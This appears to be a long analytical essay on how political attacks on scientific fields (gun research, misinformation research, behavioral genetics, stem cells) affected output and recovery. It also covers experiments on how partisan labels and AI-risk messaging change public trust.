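The second Trump administration dismantled much of the CDC's part of this work. In April 2025 it laid off more than 2,400 of the agency's employees. The Division of Violence Prevention lost about three-quarters of its staff, according to the University of Michigan's *CDC data is helping combat gun violence*. Dozens of people who ran the public database of gun deaths and injuries also lost their jobs. A second round of layoffs in October removed much of the rest of the injury center, according to Axios' *CDC cuts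 put injury tracking and prevention in limbo* (2025). NRA-ILA welcomed the April layoffs and called the center the "epicenter" of anti-gun work at the CDC.

A House bill in September 2025 would have cut the $25 million for firearm research to zero, according to Giffords' *House Republicans Defund Critical Gun Violence Prevention Programs* (2025), but Congress kept the full amount in the final 2026 budget. In July 2026, Stolberg found in *Trump administration guts efforts to prevent gun violence, suppressing reports* (2026) that the administration was still paying grants from the Biden years but had funded no new gun research, and that it had never awarded $12.9 million in grants announced in 2024. Officials had also taken down a surgeon general's advisory on gun violence and a report on laws that let judges order guns removed from dangerous people.

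Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told a House hearing that gun violence is "a law enforcement issue and not public health." A White House spokeswoman said the administration had stopped funding wasteful and counterproductive programs. If so, the cuts are a policy choice that elected officials are entitled to make. Saving money is a less plausible reason for removing finished reports. A day after Stolberg asked for comment, the administration posted notices of future violence studies, but the notices did not mention firearms.

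In 1996 gun-injury researchers feared Congress. By 2026 Congress had clearly stated that their work was legal and had appropriated money for it, but neither step obliged the executive branch to award new grants. Some researchers turned to the states for funding. The New Jersey Gun Violence Research Center (2026) raised its annual grants from about $700,000 to $1.1 million and received far more applications than usual.

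### Online misinformation: the charge of censorship

Misinformation researchers study how false claims spread online and what makes people believe them. The Stanford Internet Observatory was one of the field's best-known centers. It was founded in 2019 under Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. With the University of Washington, it ran the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false and misleading claims about the 2020 and 2022 elections.

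The partnership also reported posts to platforms. Its analysts opened a "ticket" for a suspicious claim and could send it to the platforms and to election officials. The Washington Examiner's *Stanford researcher minimized DHS role for 2020 election 'censorship' group* describes one ticket about a tweet on mail-in ballots in Georgia. The ticket's listed recipients included a Homeland Security task force, Twitter, Facebook and TikTok. Twitter later took the tweet down. The partnership's final report, *The Long Fuse* (2021), states that platforms labeled, blocked or removed about 35% of the links analysts sent them.

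Critics conclude that officials used universities to do what the First Amendment forbids them to do directly. Their argument doesn't depend on any researcher having been dishonest. A platform that hears from a university working alongside a security agency may feel it has little choice, and the person whose post it removes has no way to appeal.

The researchers reply that they only reported posts, and the companies decided how to handle them under their own rules. Platforms left most of the links alone, which supports the researchers' account but doesn't settle whether officials pressured the platforms over the rest. In June 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court dismissed a related case against the government because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials caused the removal of their posts. The Court did not decide when persuasion becomes coercion.

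By then the Stanford group had largely lost. The House Judiciary Committee, under Republican Jim Jordan, subpoenaed it in April 2023 and later questioned Stamos, according to committee posts in The Washington Times' *Big win*. Conservative groups sued the observatory and its researchers three times. Stanford spent millions of dollars on legal defense, and the committee published the names of students who had worked at the observatory, Platformer reported in *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*. Michigan Public (2024) reported that researchers at several universities also faced online harassment.

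In June 2024 the observatory's research director left after Stanford did not renew her contract, and others on the eight-person team were told to look for other jobs. The election research ended. Legal costs had damaged the observatory before any court could decide whether the accusations were true. Work on child safety continued under another professor, along with a journal and a conference, and Stanford denied that it was dismantling anything. Jordan treated this as a victory and posted "Free speech wins again!", as Jackson (2024) recounts in *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research*.

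### The 2025 grant terminations and who chose them

On his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, President Trump signed an order accusing the previous government of infringing on free speech "under the guise of combatting 'misinformation'" (quoted in Eos). In April the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic science, announced that it would not support research "with the goal of combating 'misinformation'" that could be used to infringe on protected speech. It then began canceling grants, and by mid-May it had ended more than 1,400, worth over $1 billion, according to *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* (Myers, 2025). Most concerned diversity and inclusion, while scores dealt with online content. The NIH canceled at least a dozen projects on misinformation and conspiracy theories, and the Pentagon cut a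 social science program that had studied Russian propaganda.

Few of the canceled projects did anything like the work that had led to the charge against the Stanford partnership. Lisa Fazio, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, lost a grant to study why people come to believe a lie they have heard several times. A team at the Rochester Institute of Technology was designing a tool to detect fake videos. Eric Wustrow, a computer engineer in Colorado, studied how to get around censorship in China, and he suspected that officials had seen the word "censorship" and misunderstood it. *The New York Times*, for which Myers was writing, reviewed summaries of the grants and found none that called for censoring content.

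Researchers had no way to contest the decision within the agency, though they would have had a chance to respond to an accusation of fraud. NSF's *Updates on priorities* (2025) explains that they had no grounds for appeal because the agency had not accused them of misconduct or of breaking the terms of their grants.

On June 23, 2025, a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction that reinstated a number of awards. The NSF then had to advise universities what to do when the lead researcher had already left or the project had fallen badly behind, which suggests how much a few months' interruption can damage research.

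Zachary Terrell worked at the NSF with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting group. On May 19, 2025, he wrote that the White House had just sent him "a list of misinformation related grants that should be terminated," according to records released in October 2026. He also used a list from the Florida governor's office, according to FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026). In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told Congress that the White House was "not involved in which proposals get funding" at the NSF. A White House spokesperson said afterward that he had been speaking only for his own office.

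The messages are good evidence that political staff, not only scientific reviewers, picked out misinformation grants by topic. They do not show how many grants the NSF canceled because of the White House list, since the government blacked out the list's contents.

### Behavioral genetics: attack from inside the university

Behavioral geneticists study how much genetic differences account for differences in behavior, ability and mental illness. They compare identical twins with fraternal twins, or adopted children with their biological and adoptive parents, and now also analyze DNA directly. Hostility to the field came mostly from other academics and left-wing activists, while the state usually funded the research.

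The sociologist Aaron Panofsky recounts the history of behavioural genetics in *Misbehaving Science* (2014), drawing on interviews with many of the people involved. Around 1960, the field's founders wanted to leave eugenics behind. They brought together psychologists, geneticists and people who bred mice and dogs, hoping that a broad membership and careful animal research would keep them out of arguments about race.

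In 1969 Arthur Jensen, an educational psychologist at Berkeley, wrote in the *Harvard Educational Review* that genes might well explain part of the gap in average IQ between black and white Americans. Some of the replies were scientific. The geneticist Richard Lewontin pointed out that a trait can be entirely heritable within two groups while the difference between them is entirely environmental. If a farmer sows mixed seed in rich soil and the same mix in poor soil, genes explain why plants differ in height within each plot, but the soil explains why the plants in one plot are taller on average. The psychologist Leon Kamin showed in 1974 that Cyril Burt, whose twin studies Jensen had relied on, had reported the same correlation, 0.771, for samples of different sizes, an implausible coincidence.

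Other critics objected to the subject being studied at all. Students disrupted Jensen's classes, and he needed police protection. Protesters at the London School of Economics punched the psychologist Hans Eysenck, who had defended Jensen. In Boston, the psychiatrist Stanley Walzer was screening newborn boys for an extra Y chromosome, which some scientists had linked to crime, and following their development. The group Science for the People objected that labelling the boys could harm them and that their parents had not given proper consent. Harvard's medical faculty voted by a large majority to let Walzer continue, but the campaign wore him down and he ended the screening in 1975. The consent problem was real, so the case is only partly an example of political delegitimization.

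In 1992 the NIH withdrew its funding for a University of Maryland conference on genetics and crime after critics called it racist. The organizers won an appeal and held the conference in 1995, but protesters broke into it.

Panofsky's main finding is that the attacks made the researchers who stayed in the field much less able to discipline one another. Many behavioral geneticists disagreed with Jensen but defended his right to publish, and they came to see criticism of any kind as political. Animal researchers and geneticists who disliked the quarrel drifted to other fields. The psychologists who remained united against critics, and some found that provocation brought attention. In 1995 the president of the Behavior Genetics Association, Glayde Whitney, suggested in his address that racial differences in murder rates had a genetic basis. Members walked out, and two of the association's officers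 resigned in protest.

By this account, the accusation of racism drove away some of the people best placed to answer racist claims from within the field. This is an interpretation, and the split had other causes too, such as new laboratory methods that were drawing animal researchers toward neuroscience.

The critics had historical reasons for suspicion. American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under laws that eugenicists had promoted, and the Supreme Court upheld such a law in 1927. Behavioural genetics also had personal and financial links to eugenics. Harry Laughlin, whose figures had helped to restrict immigration in 1924, was the first president of the Pioneer Fund, which later gave money to Jensen and to a well-known study of separated twins in Minnesota. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that where people are eager to believe that a disadvantaged group is inferior, they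 will overrate weak evidence for it, and any mistake will harm the group. He concludes that researchers should meet a higher standard of proof, and perhaps leave some questions alone.

That argument is persuasive when applied to claims about race and intelligence, but much less so when applied to the rest of the field. Psychiatrists once blamed schizophrenia on cold mothers, and twin and adoption studies helped to discredit the idea. A general suspicion of behavioral genetics would also have made that mistake harder to correct.

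### Attackers, instruments and duration

| Field | Main attackers | Instruments | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun injuries | The NRA and allies in Congress; since 2025 the administration | A rule against advocacy and a matching cut; later layoffs and unawarded grants | About 24 years to new dedicated funding; renewed cuts since 2025 |
| Online misinformation | A House committee and private litigants; since 2025 the White House and agencies | Subpoenas, lawsuits and canceled grants | Since 2023, and continuing |
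| Behavioral genetics | Academics and activists | Protest, accusations of racism and pressure on institutions | Fiercest in the 1970s, with later flare-ups |

In each case the opponents could point to something real: a newsletter about pickets, a list of reported tweets, an article about race. They harmed the wider field by treating that one item as typical of everyone in it.

Behavioral genetics faced the longest hostility but probably lost the least research output. Federal agencies kept funding twin studies, and in 2018 geneticists published an analysis of schooling using DNA from 1.1 million people. Gun researchers faced much less abuse from their colleagues but lost their main funder. This suggests that funding affects how much research a field produces more than reputation does, although reputation affected who chose to work in behavioral genetics and what they were willing to say.

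Private funders could do only part of what the government had done. They were free to fund gun research, as they were to fund embryonic stem cell research when federal rules limited it, but large private sums for gun research came mainly after Sandy Hook, about 17 years after the Dickey Amendment. A foundation grant also could not protect the Stanford researchers from a subpoena.

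## Publication, grant and career data: the damage and the time to recover

Stark and Shah could not tell how much of the shortfall in gun research the Dickey Amendment had caused. Economists who study science estimate such effects with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much the affected group's output changed after an event, then subtract the change over the same years in a similar, unaffected group. The method assumes that both groups' output would have changed by the same amount without the event. Researchers can check whether the two groups followed the same trend before the event, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it.

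### Dismissed scientists and bombed laboratories

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law expelling Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university staff. A decade later, Allied bombs destroyed many university laboratories. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses the two events to test whether research depends more on people or on buildings. Strong departments usually have both good people and good buildings, so simply comparing strong and weak departments can't separate the two effects. But the dismissals and the bombs hit departments unevenly, for reasons that had little to do with research quality. Göttingen lost more than half its mathematicians, while some departments elsewhere lost nobody.

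Waldinger compared how output changed at the departments that suffered most and at those that suffered little. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between departments. Losing 10% of its buildings lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter as much. The effect of the bombing later disappeared, but departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, the last year in his data and 47 years after the law.

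A government with money can rebuild a laboratory in a few years, but a department that loses its leading scientists also loses their ability to attract good colleagues. According to Waldinger's earlier work on the same dismissals, the scientists who stayed do not seem to have become less productive, so the lasting harm probably came from weaker hiring.

The Nazis dismissed scholars mostly for their ancestry and across all disciplines, so these figures show the damage from dismissals, not from delegitimizing a field. They also leave out any harm that affected all German departments equally, because they come from comparing those departments with each other. But many of the exiles kept working in Britain and the United States, so science as a whole lost less than Germany did.

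### The 2001 limits on stem cell funding

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and scientists obtained them by destroying embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research only on cell lines that already existed. Most of those lines were contaminated with mouse cells, which made them a poor basis for treatments. Bush objected to destroying embryos but did not accuse the researchers of partisanship or fraud, so we can use this case to study the effects of a funding limit largely separate from those of a political label.

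In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) took 16 founding papers on these cells and counted the papers citing them each year, separately for authors in the United States and abroad. The American share might have fallen anyway as other countries spent more on science, so for comparison they made the same count for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had also pioneered this method in 1998, and no policy restricted it.

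American work building on the founding stem cell papers fell 35 to 40% short of the expected level. The gap was widest in 2003, when adjusted American output was 40% of the foreign level. By 2007, American and foreign output were statistically indistinguishable.

The 25 leading research universities recovered almost completely after 2003, but other American institutions had not fully caught up by 2007. The leading universities could raise private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Scientists who also held federal grants had to keep the privately funded work in a physically separate laboratory, which took time and money to set up. Several states also promised funds, but the first state grants came in December 2005, after the rebound had begun.

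Foreign partners helped as well. Papers that Americans wrote with colleagues abroad dipped in 2001 and then showed no further effect, while papers by Americans alone fell much more. Israel, Singapore, Sweden and Britain had more permissive rules than the United States.

The policy's own share of the shortfall is harder to estimate. The gap opened in 2001, and much of the research published that year must have begun before August. Furman and colleagues attribute the early drop partly to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the administration froze the first round of federal grant proposals. When they used research on adult and animal stem cells as the comparison group instead, they found a clear gap only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this comparison because scientists could switch between the two kinds of work. But if Americans had simply switched to the unrestricted cells, the gap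 should have been wider than in the main comparison. The narrower gap suggests either that caution spread to neighboring research or that the main comparison overstates the damage.

### The boycott after the First World War

In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, 14 of them Nobel laureates in science, signed a manifesto defending their country's conduct in Belgium. Near the end of the war, Allied scientists declared that they could not resume personal relations with their enemies until the Central Powers could rejoin "the concert of civilized nations." They then founded an International Research Council that kept German, Austrian, Hungarian and Bulgarian scientists out of most international meetings. Scientists excluded other scientists because of their allegiance, regardless of what any individual had published.

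*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured the separation using journal delivery times and citations, among other data. Arrival stamps at Harvard's library show that a German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. In scientific papers, the share of citations going to recent work from the other camp fell by about 85% relative to citations of work from home. Citations of the other camp's prewar papers did not fall in the same way. Most scientists therefore probably didn't know about the new papers, since a patriotic refusal to cite the enemy would presumably have reduced citations of the old ones too.

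Iaria and colleagues estimated the damage by comparing scientists who had relied on leading research from the other camp with scientists who had relied on research from home. American biochemists, unlike American biologists, had depended heavily on foreign work, and after 1914 their output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. The most productive scientists lost far more output in absolute terms than the others.

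The war could have caused such a drop even without any loss of contact. But the result held when chemists, who did most of the weapons work, were left out, and more than 6,500 obituaries gave no sign that scientists who relied on foreign research had died in greater numbers. The estimate covers the war and the boycott together, so the effect the boycott would have had alone is unknown.

The Council ended the boycott in June 1926. Germany sent 70 delegates to the mathematicians' congress in 1912, none in 1920 or 1924, and 106 in 1928.

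### What researchers did after Congress attacked their grants

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, proposed canceling five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behavior. The House rejected his amendment by two votes. That October, a congressional staff member sent the NIH the wrong document, a conservative Christian lobbying group's list of more than 250 grants. The NIH reviewed every grant on the list, defended them all and withdrew no money.

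For *The Chilling Effect*, the sociologist Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the researchers involved and then sent a survey to all 162. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said they now removed words such as "gay," "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and summaries of their grant proposals. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk,'" one wrote. Another 7% redesigned studies to make them less sensitive, and 17% dropped studies or did not renew them. Four people changed jobs because of the controversy, including one who left the country and one who left academic research. About 10% were proud to be on the list, and some called it a badge of honor, though they censored themselves too.

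Half the group did not answer the survey, which could bias the results in either direction. Three researchers declined because they feared the data might be subpoenaed, which suggests that the survey missed some of the most frightened, but eight others were eager to take part. Even if none of the 80 who did not reply had changed any wording or dropped any studies, about 26% of the whole group would have changed wording and about 9% would have dropped studies.

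The survey has no comparison group, and Kempner acknowledges that it cannot prove the controversy caused the changes. The researchers were recalling events two or three years old, and scientists always shape proposals to suit funders. Even so, the attack evidently changed what some established scientists studied, although nobody lost a grant because of it. The survey did not include students who might have entered the field but chose another. Colleagues can also make a topic dangerous to study. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* reports surveys in which 9 to 25% of academics and 43% of doctoral students supported campaigns to dismiss scholars for reporting controversial findings.

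### The 2025 terminations

Kempner noticed that after researchers removed the controversial words, nobody could use keyword searches to tell whether funding for the field had fallen. In 2025 the NIH created the same problem on a much larger scale by telling staff to have "DEI language" (words about diversity, equity and inclusion) removed from grants that did not support DEI activities.

Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, followed 37,790 continuing NIH grants through the change. NIH uses software to classify projects by their descriptions and estimate how much it spends on subjects such as minority health. Of the projects counted as minority health research in 2024, 99.4% stayed in the category if their summaries were unchanged, but only 15.7% did if the new summary no longer named a racial or ethnic group. The reworded projects kept their funding, yet anyone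 relying on the official totals would conclude that minority health research had shrunk. It is unclear from the records how much of the research really changed, since researchers might have altered their studies along with the words. Rewording was often not enough to protect grants naming sexual and gender minorities, which were 37.8 percentage points more likely to be terminated than other grants, after adjusting for flagged words, institute and type of grant.

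Economists are a useful test of self-censorship because few of them depend on federal grants. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) examined about 28,000 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026, comparing authors at American universities that rely heavily on federal research money with those at universities that rely on it less. After lists of flagged words became public in early 2025, the share of papers using flagged words about gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities, relative to the others. That is a considerable drop, since only about 11% of all the papers had such content. The drop also appeared in papers that acknowledged no federal funding, which suggests fear more than lost grants.

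But the estimate is fragile. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it falls to 1.2 points, indistinguishable from zero, when Rohner and colleagues classify authors by their own university instead of their team's. The total number of papers did not fall more at the dependent universities than at others, so if the effect is real, economists kept publishing but moved away from certain subjects and words.

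Laboratory fields may react differently, because their researchers cannot work without grants. *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans' lung health* reports that the grant cancellations disrupted more than 380 clinical trials. Courts reversed many of the cancellations, and in February 2026 Congress rejected a proposed 40% cut to the NIH and slightly increased its budget. But a trial that has stopped treating patients may be impossible to repair.

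Some of the cuts affected early-career researchers. *Impacts on faculty following political shifts and grant terminations* recounts that the NIH ended every award in a program for hiring new faculty, whatever the recipients studied. The NIH also terminated fellowships for doctoral students. Jaramillo and Harkness (2026), in *Patterns and implications of 2025 NIH-F31 grant terminations*, describe students waiting through freezes, appeals and reinstatements without knowing whether they had funding. In another survey, *The ship is going down and we are powerless*, relatively few of the scientists who train others said they would choose a scientific career again if they were in graduate school now. Their answers measure morale, and it will take years of career records to show how many people actually leave.

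### Recovery times

The table applies the three clocks to each field covered so far, and to two groups of scientists who suffered for their ancestry, politics or nationality. Numbers in parentheses are years since the main act of suppression.

| Field or group | Main act | First permission to publish | Official rehabilitation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet genetics | Ban, 1948 | 1952, for criticism of Lysenko (4) | 1964–65 (16) | No agreed date; after 1965 |
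| Soviet cybernetics | Press attacks and withdrawn books, 1950 | 1955 (5) | 1959 council (9) or 1961 party congress (11) | No earlier level to return to |
| Soviet physics | Planned conference canceled, 1949 | Never barred | Not needed | No general fall in output known |
| Chinese genetics | Rival's monopoly, 1952 | 1956 (4) | 1956 (4), later disrupted | No agreed date; national society in 1978 (26) |
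| Chinese sociology | Abolition, 1952 | 1957 (5), withdrawn within months | 1979 (27) | Not by the mid-1980s (over 30) |
| US gun-injury research | Dickey Amendment, 1996 | Never barred | 2013 by the president (17); 2018 by Congress (22) | No date; dedicated money in 2020 (24), new cuts since 2025 |
| US misinformation research | Subpoenas, 2023 | Never barred | None by December 2026 | None yet |
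| Behavioral genetics | No single act; hostility from 1969 | Never barred | Not needed | Output probably fell little |
| US embryonic stem cells | Funding limits, 2001 | Never barred | 2009 (8) | 2007 (6) |
| US research on sexual behavior | Attack in Congress, 2003 | Never barred | NIH defense, 2004 (under 1) | Not measured |
| Scientists in Nazi Germany | Dismissals, 1933 | Varied with exile | Fall of the regime, 1945 (12) | Not by 1980 in the departments that lost them (47) |
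| Scientists of the Central Powers | Boycott, 1919 | Never barred at home | 1926 (7) | About 1928 for congresses (9) |

In the stem cell row, the time to recover depends heavily on definitions. Bush's rule let scientists publish and use private money, so the first clock does not apply. American output had caught up by 2007, about six years after the policy began, but President Obama did not lift the limits until March 2009, seven and a half years after they began. Output therefore recovered before the field was rehabilitated, the reverse of the usual order.

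Six years is only one defensible estimate of the recovery time. The leading universities had nearly recovered after about three years, and the others needed more than six. "Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the data no longer showed a detectable gap.

A return to the normal rate also doesn't replace the work that scientists didn't do in the meantime. If American laboratories would otherwise have produced 100 follow-on papers a year from 2001 to 2007, the estimates of Furman and colleagues imply that they fell short by 51 in 2001, by 59 in each of the next two years and by 29 in each of the four after that. The total shortfall is 285 papers out of 700, or nearly three years of work.

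The other end dates can be disputed for different reasons. Historians of Soviet and Chinese science have no parallel field like RNA interference to show what output would otherwise have been. A field can also change so much, as cybernetics did, that it has no old level to regain. Official rehabilitation is easier to date, but the date chosen could be that of a president's order, a law or the first grant.

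The longest delays mostly followed the loss of teachers and students. Among the fields with a measured loss, stem cell research recovered fastest, and its researchers had kept their posts and found other money. Gun research is an exception, because its researchers waited a long time for federal money even though no one had closed their university departments. Most of the mass dismissals also took place under dictatorships, which harmed science in many other ways, so the table alone can't show that losing people delays recovery. Waldinger's comparison is better evidence for that, because all the departments he compared went through the same dictatorship and war.

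## Experiments on how party labels change trust in research

Party-cue experiments randomly attach a party's name to a claim or policy without changing the research or its budget. This is roughly the reverse of the 2001 stem cell limits, which took money from a field that had almost no political label.

People's reactions to a party cue usually depend on their own party, so researchers calculate its effect separately for each party. Suppose Democrats and Republicans like a proposal equally until they learn that Republican leaders support it. If agreement then rises by 5 points among Republicans and falls by 10 among Democrats, the cue has created a 15-point gap. Some designs also include bipartisan support. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes a 2014 experiment by Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook in which readers saw an endorsement from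 their own party, an endorsement from the other party, strong or weak endorsement from both parties, or no endorsement. Comparing these versions helps distinguish dislike of the other party from a reaction to politicians in general.

### Cues from politicians

Republicans have become much more skeptical of climate science since the 1990s. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue that this was a backlash against statements by leading Democrats, rather than simply Republicans following their own leaders. The researchers combined nearly 200 polls into measures of climate skepticism since 1986 and used software to track what politicians said in the news. Skepticism, including among Republicans, moved with cues from party leaders, especially Democratic ones.

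Polls and news coverage can move together for other reasons. For instance, Democrats may talk more about the climate when Congress is considering an expensive bill that Republicans dislike. Merkley and Stecula therefore added a party-cue experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited online, and its results also pointed to a backlash. If they are right, politicians who support a field can give it a party label, as can those who attack it.

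Politicians don't have this much influence on every subject. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate skepticism among conservatives but did not predict their doubts about evolution. Many people have religious reasons to reject evolution whatever politicians say. Few have a comparable reason to believe or disbelieve a claim about AI systems, so AI risk is probably closer to climate change in this respect.

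Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, had different partisan sources correct false claims about the scientific consensus. Corrections worked best when they came from Republicans, who were speaking against their party's interest.

An endorsement can backfire on average. In October 2020, before COVID-19 vaccines were available, *Endorsements vs. information* tested vaccine endorsements by President Trump and by Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert. Trump's endorsement lowered the share of people who intended to get vaccinated by about 9 percentage points, and its effect differed by party. Fauci's raised the share by 5.5 points, with no difference between the parties. When people saw both, Fauci's endorsement canceled the effects of Trump's. Reactions to Trump may have been unusually strong because a presidential election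 was weeks away.

### When scientists take sides

In those cases politicians supplied the cue, but scientists can also label themselves. *Nature*, one of the world's leading scientific journals, endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, surveyed 4,260 Americans the following summer. Half of them, chosen at random, read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang then estimated this equation:

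trust = a + b × (read endorsement × Trump supporter) + c × (read endorsement × Biden supporter) + d × (Trump supporter) + error

Here b is the endorsement's effect on Trump supporters, c is its effect on Biden supporters, and d is the difference in trust between the two groups without it. For trust in *Nature* to give well-informed advice, d was −0.39 standard deviations, b was −0.85 and c was +0.11. Reading about the endorsement therefore widened the gap in trust from 0.39 to 1.35 standard deviations. It also lowered Trump supporters' rating of the journal's impartiality by 0.63 standard deviations.

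Reading about the endorsement also made Trump supporters less likely to request an article from *Nature*. When Zhang offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, 37% of Trump supporters who had not read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with about 23% of those who had. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

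Trump supporters' trust in US scientists in general fell much less, by 0.13 standard deviations on ratings of how well informed they are and 0.16 on ratings of how unbiased they are. Even this smaller drop may depend on *Nature*'s fame, because people may see a top journal, but not a minor one, as representing science. The Conversation's *When scientific journals take sides during an election* describes a separate study of the 2020 endorsements that also found a loss of trust in science, which was largest among conservatives.

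Zhang had asked people beforehand how likely it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who thought it very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. This suggests that they were responding to new information about the journal and were not just annoyed at being reminded of politics. It may also mean that a label reduces trust most when people first hear it, although a single-session experiment can't show whether trust later recovers.

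Individual scientists also lose credibility when they signal their politics. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025) found that 44% of 97,737 American academics on Twitter had taken a side on at least one of five political issues between 2016 and 2022, compared with 7% of ordinary American users. They then showed 1,704 Americans profiles of invented scientists whose gender, field, seniority and university varied at random. Each profile also included a Twitter biography and a real tweet, which together signaled the scientist's politics. The table gives the scientists' credibility relative to a politically neutral scientist.

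| Scientist's posts | All respondents | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly Democratic | −11% | About the same | −26% |
| Moderately Democratic | −7% | About the same | −16% |
| Moderately Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strongly Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

A second sample of 2,000 people gave the same main results. Strongly Republican scientists lost the most credibility, but the particular tweets may explain part of this, since even Republicans trusted those scientists less than neutral ones.

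Scientists may lose credibility even if they avoid party politics. In a further test, Republicans gave less credibility to economists who merely tweeted about research whose findings went against Republicans' views. But Zhang cites an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which climate scientists lost little or no credibility by advocating particular policies. Endorsing a candidate therefore seems riskier for scientists than supporting a policy, though the experiments used different messages, so the comparison is not conclusive.

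AI safety researchers face a further problem because people and funders connected to them may spend money on elections. Neither Zhang nor Alabrese and colleagues tested whether the public holds researchers responsible for their donors' politics. The closest evidence is the small spillover from *Nature* to scientists in general, which suggests that some of the blame might spread from donors to researchers.

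Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 128 scientists, who expected a larger loss of credibility than the experiment had found. Many said they were reluctant to share political views on social media. Some of them may be keeping quiet because they overestimate how much credibility they would lose.

### Can warnings and corrections undo the damage?

In 2015 Bolsen and Druckman tested two remedies for attacks on science, a warning before people read the attack and a correction afterward. The attacks stressed the uncertainty present in all science to cast doubt on what researchers agree on, which is what Bolsen and Druckman mean by politicization. The attacks did not mention a party, and this kind of politicization differs from calling a whole field partisan or corrupt. The 2,484 participants read about either fracking or carbon nanotubes, which are tiny carbon structures with possible uses in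 energy.

Bolsen (2018), in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, gives the average support for each technology on a scale from 1 to 7:

| What people read | Fracking | Nanotubes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Scientific information | 5.93 | 6.06 |
| The information with an attack on the science | 2.02 | 2.40 |
| A warning first, then the attack | 5.56 | 5.39 |
| The attack, then a correction | 3.72 | 4.00 |
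| The same, with encouragement to be accurate | 4.71 | 4.60 |

The warning preserved most of the effect of the scientific information. The correction alone only brought people back to about where they would have been if they had read nothing.

These effects are suspiciously large. The attack lowered support for fracking by about four standard deviations compared with the information alone, a difference that is very rare in survey experiments. By comparison, *Nature*'s endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in the journal by less than one standard deviation. The ranking of the remedies is therefore more believable than the size of their effects.

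Bolsen and Druckman got much less encouraging results on climate change, which was already a partisan issue. In July 2014 they surveyed 924 Democrats and Republicans, dividing each party by knowledge of politics and energy. A statement of the scientific consensus increased belief in human-caused climate change in every group except better-informed Republicans. An attack on the science eliminated this gain among less-informed members of both parties, and neither warnings nor corrections restored it. The attack didn't sway better-informed Democrats.

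The failure of the remedies is only limited evidence against them, because dividing the sample into four groups and five conditions left only about 35 to 57 people in each group reading any one version. Warnings may work better before the parties have taken sides. Bolsen listed attacks from partisan sources among the topics still to be tested, so these experiments do not show whether a warning would protect a field from a hostile party leader.

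### Messages about AI risk

Critics of AI safety research often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant read five headlines about either catastrophic risks from AI, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, except for a control group that read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

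The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read.

The main exception is the second experiment, in which people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. It was not an exact repeat, since its sample was entirely American and half of the second experiment's sample was British, but it is stronger evidence because it was larger.

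The critics may mean a different kind of distraction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not settle how such narratives affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A minister with a small staff may have to choose between two problems even though a survey respondent can worry about both.

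Warnings about extinction can change beliefs without persuading people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people. They want to build public pressure for regulation, so they looked for effective campaign messages and did not measure trust in researchers. Campaigners who follow their advice may win more support, but for concerns that differ from much of what AI safety researchers study.

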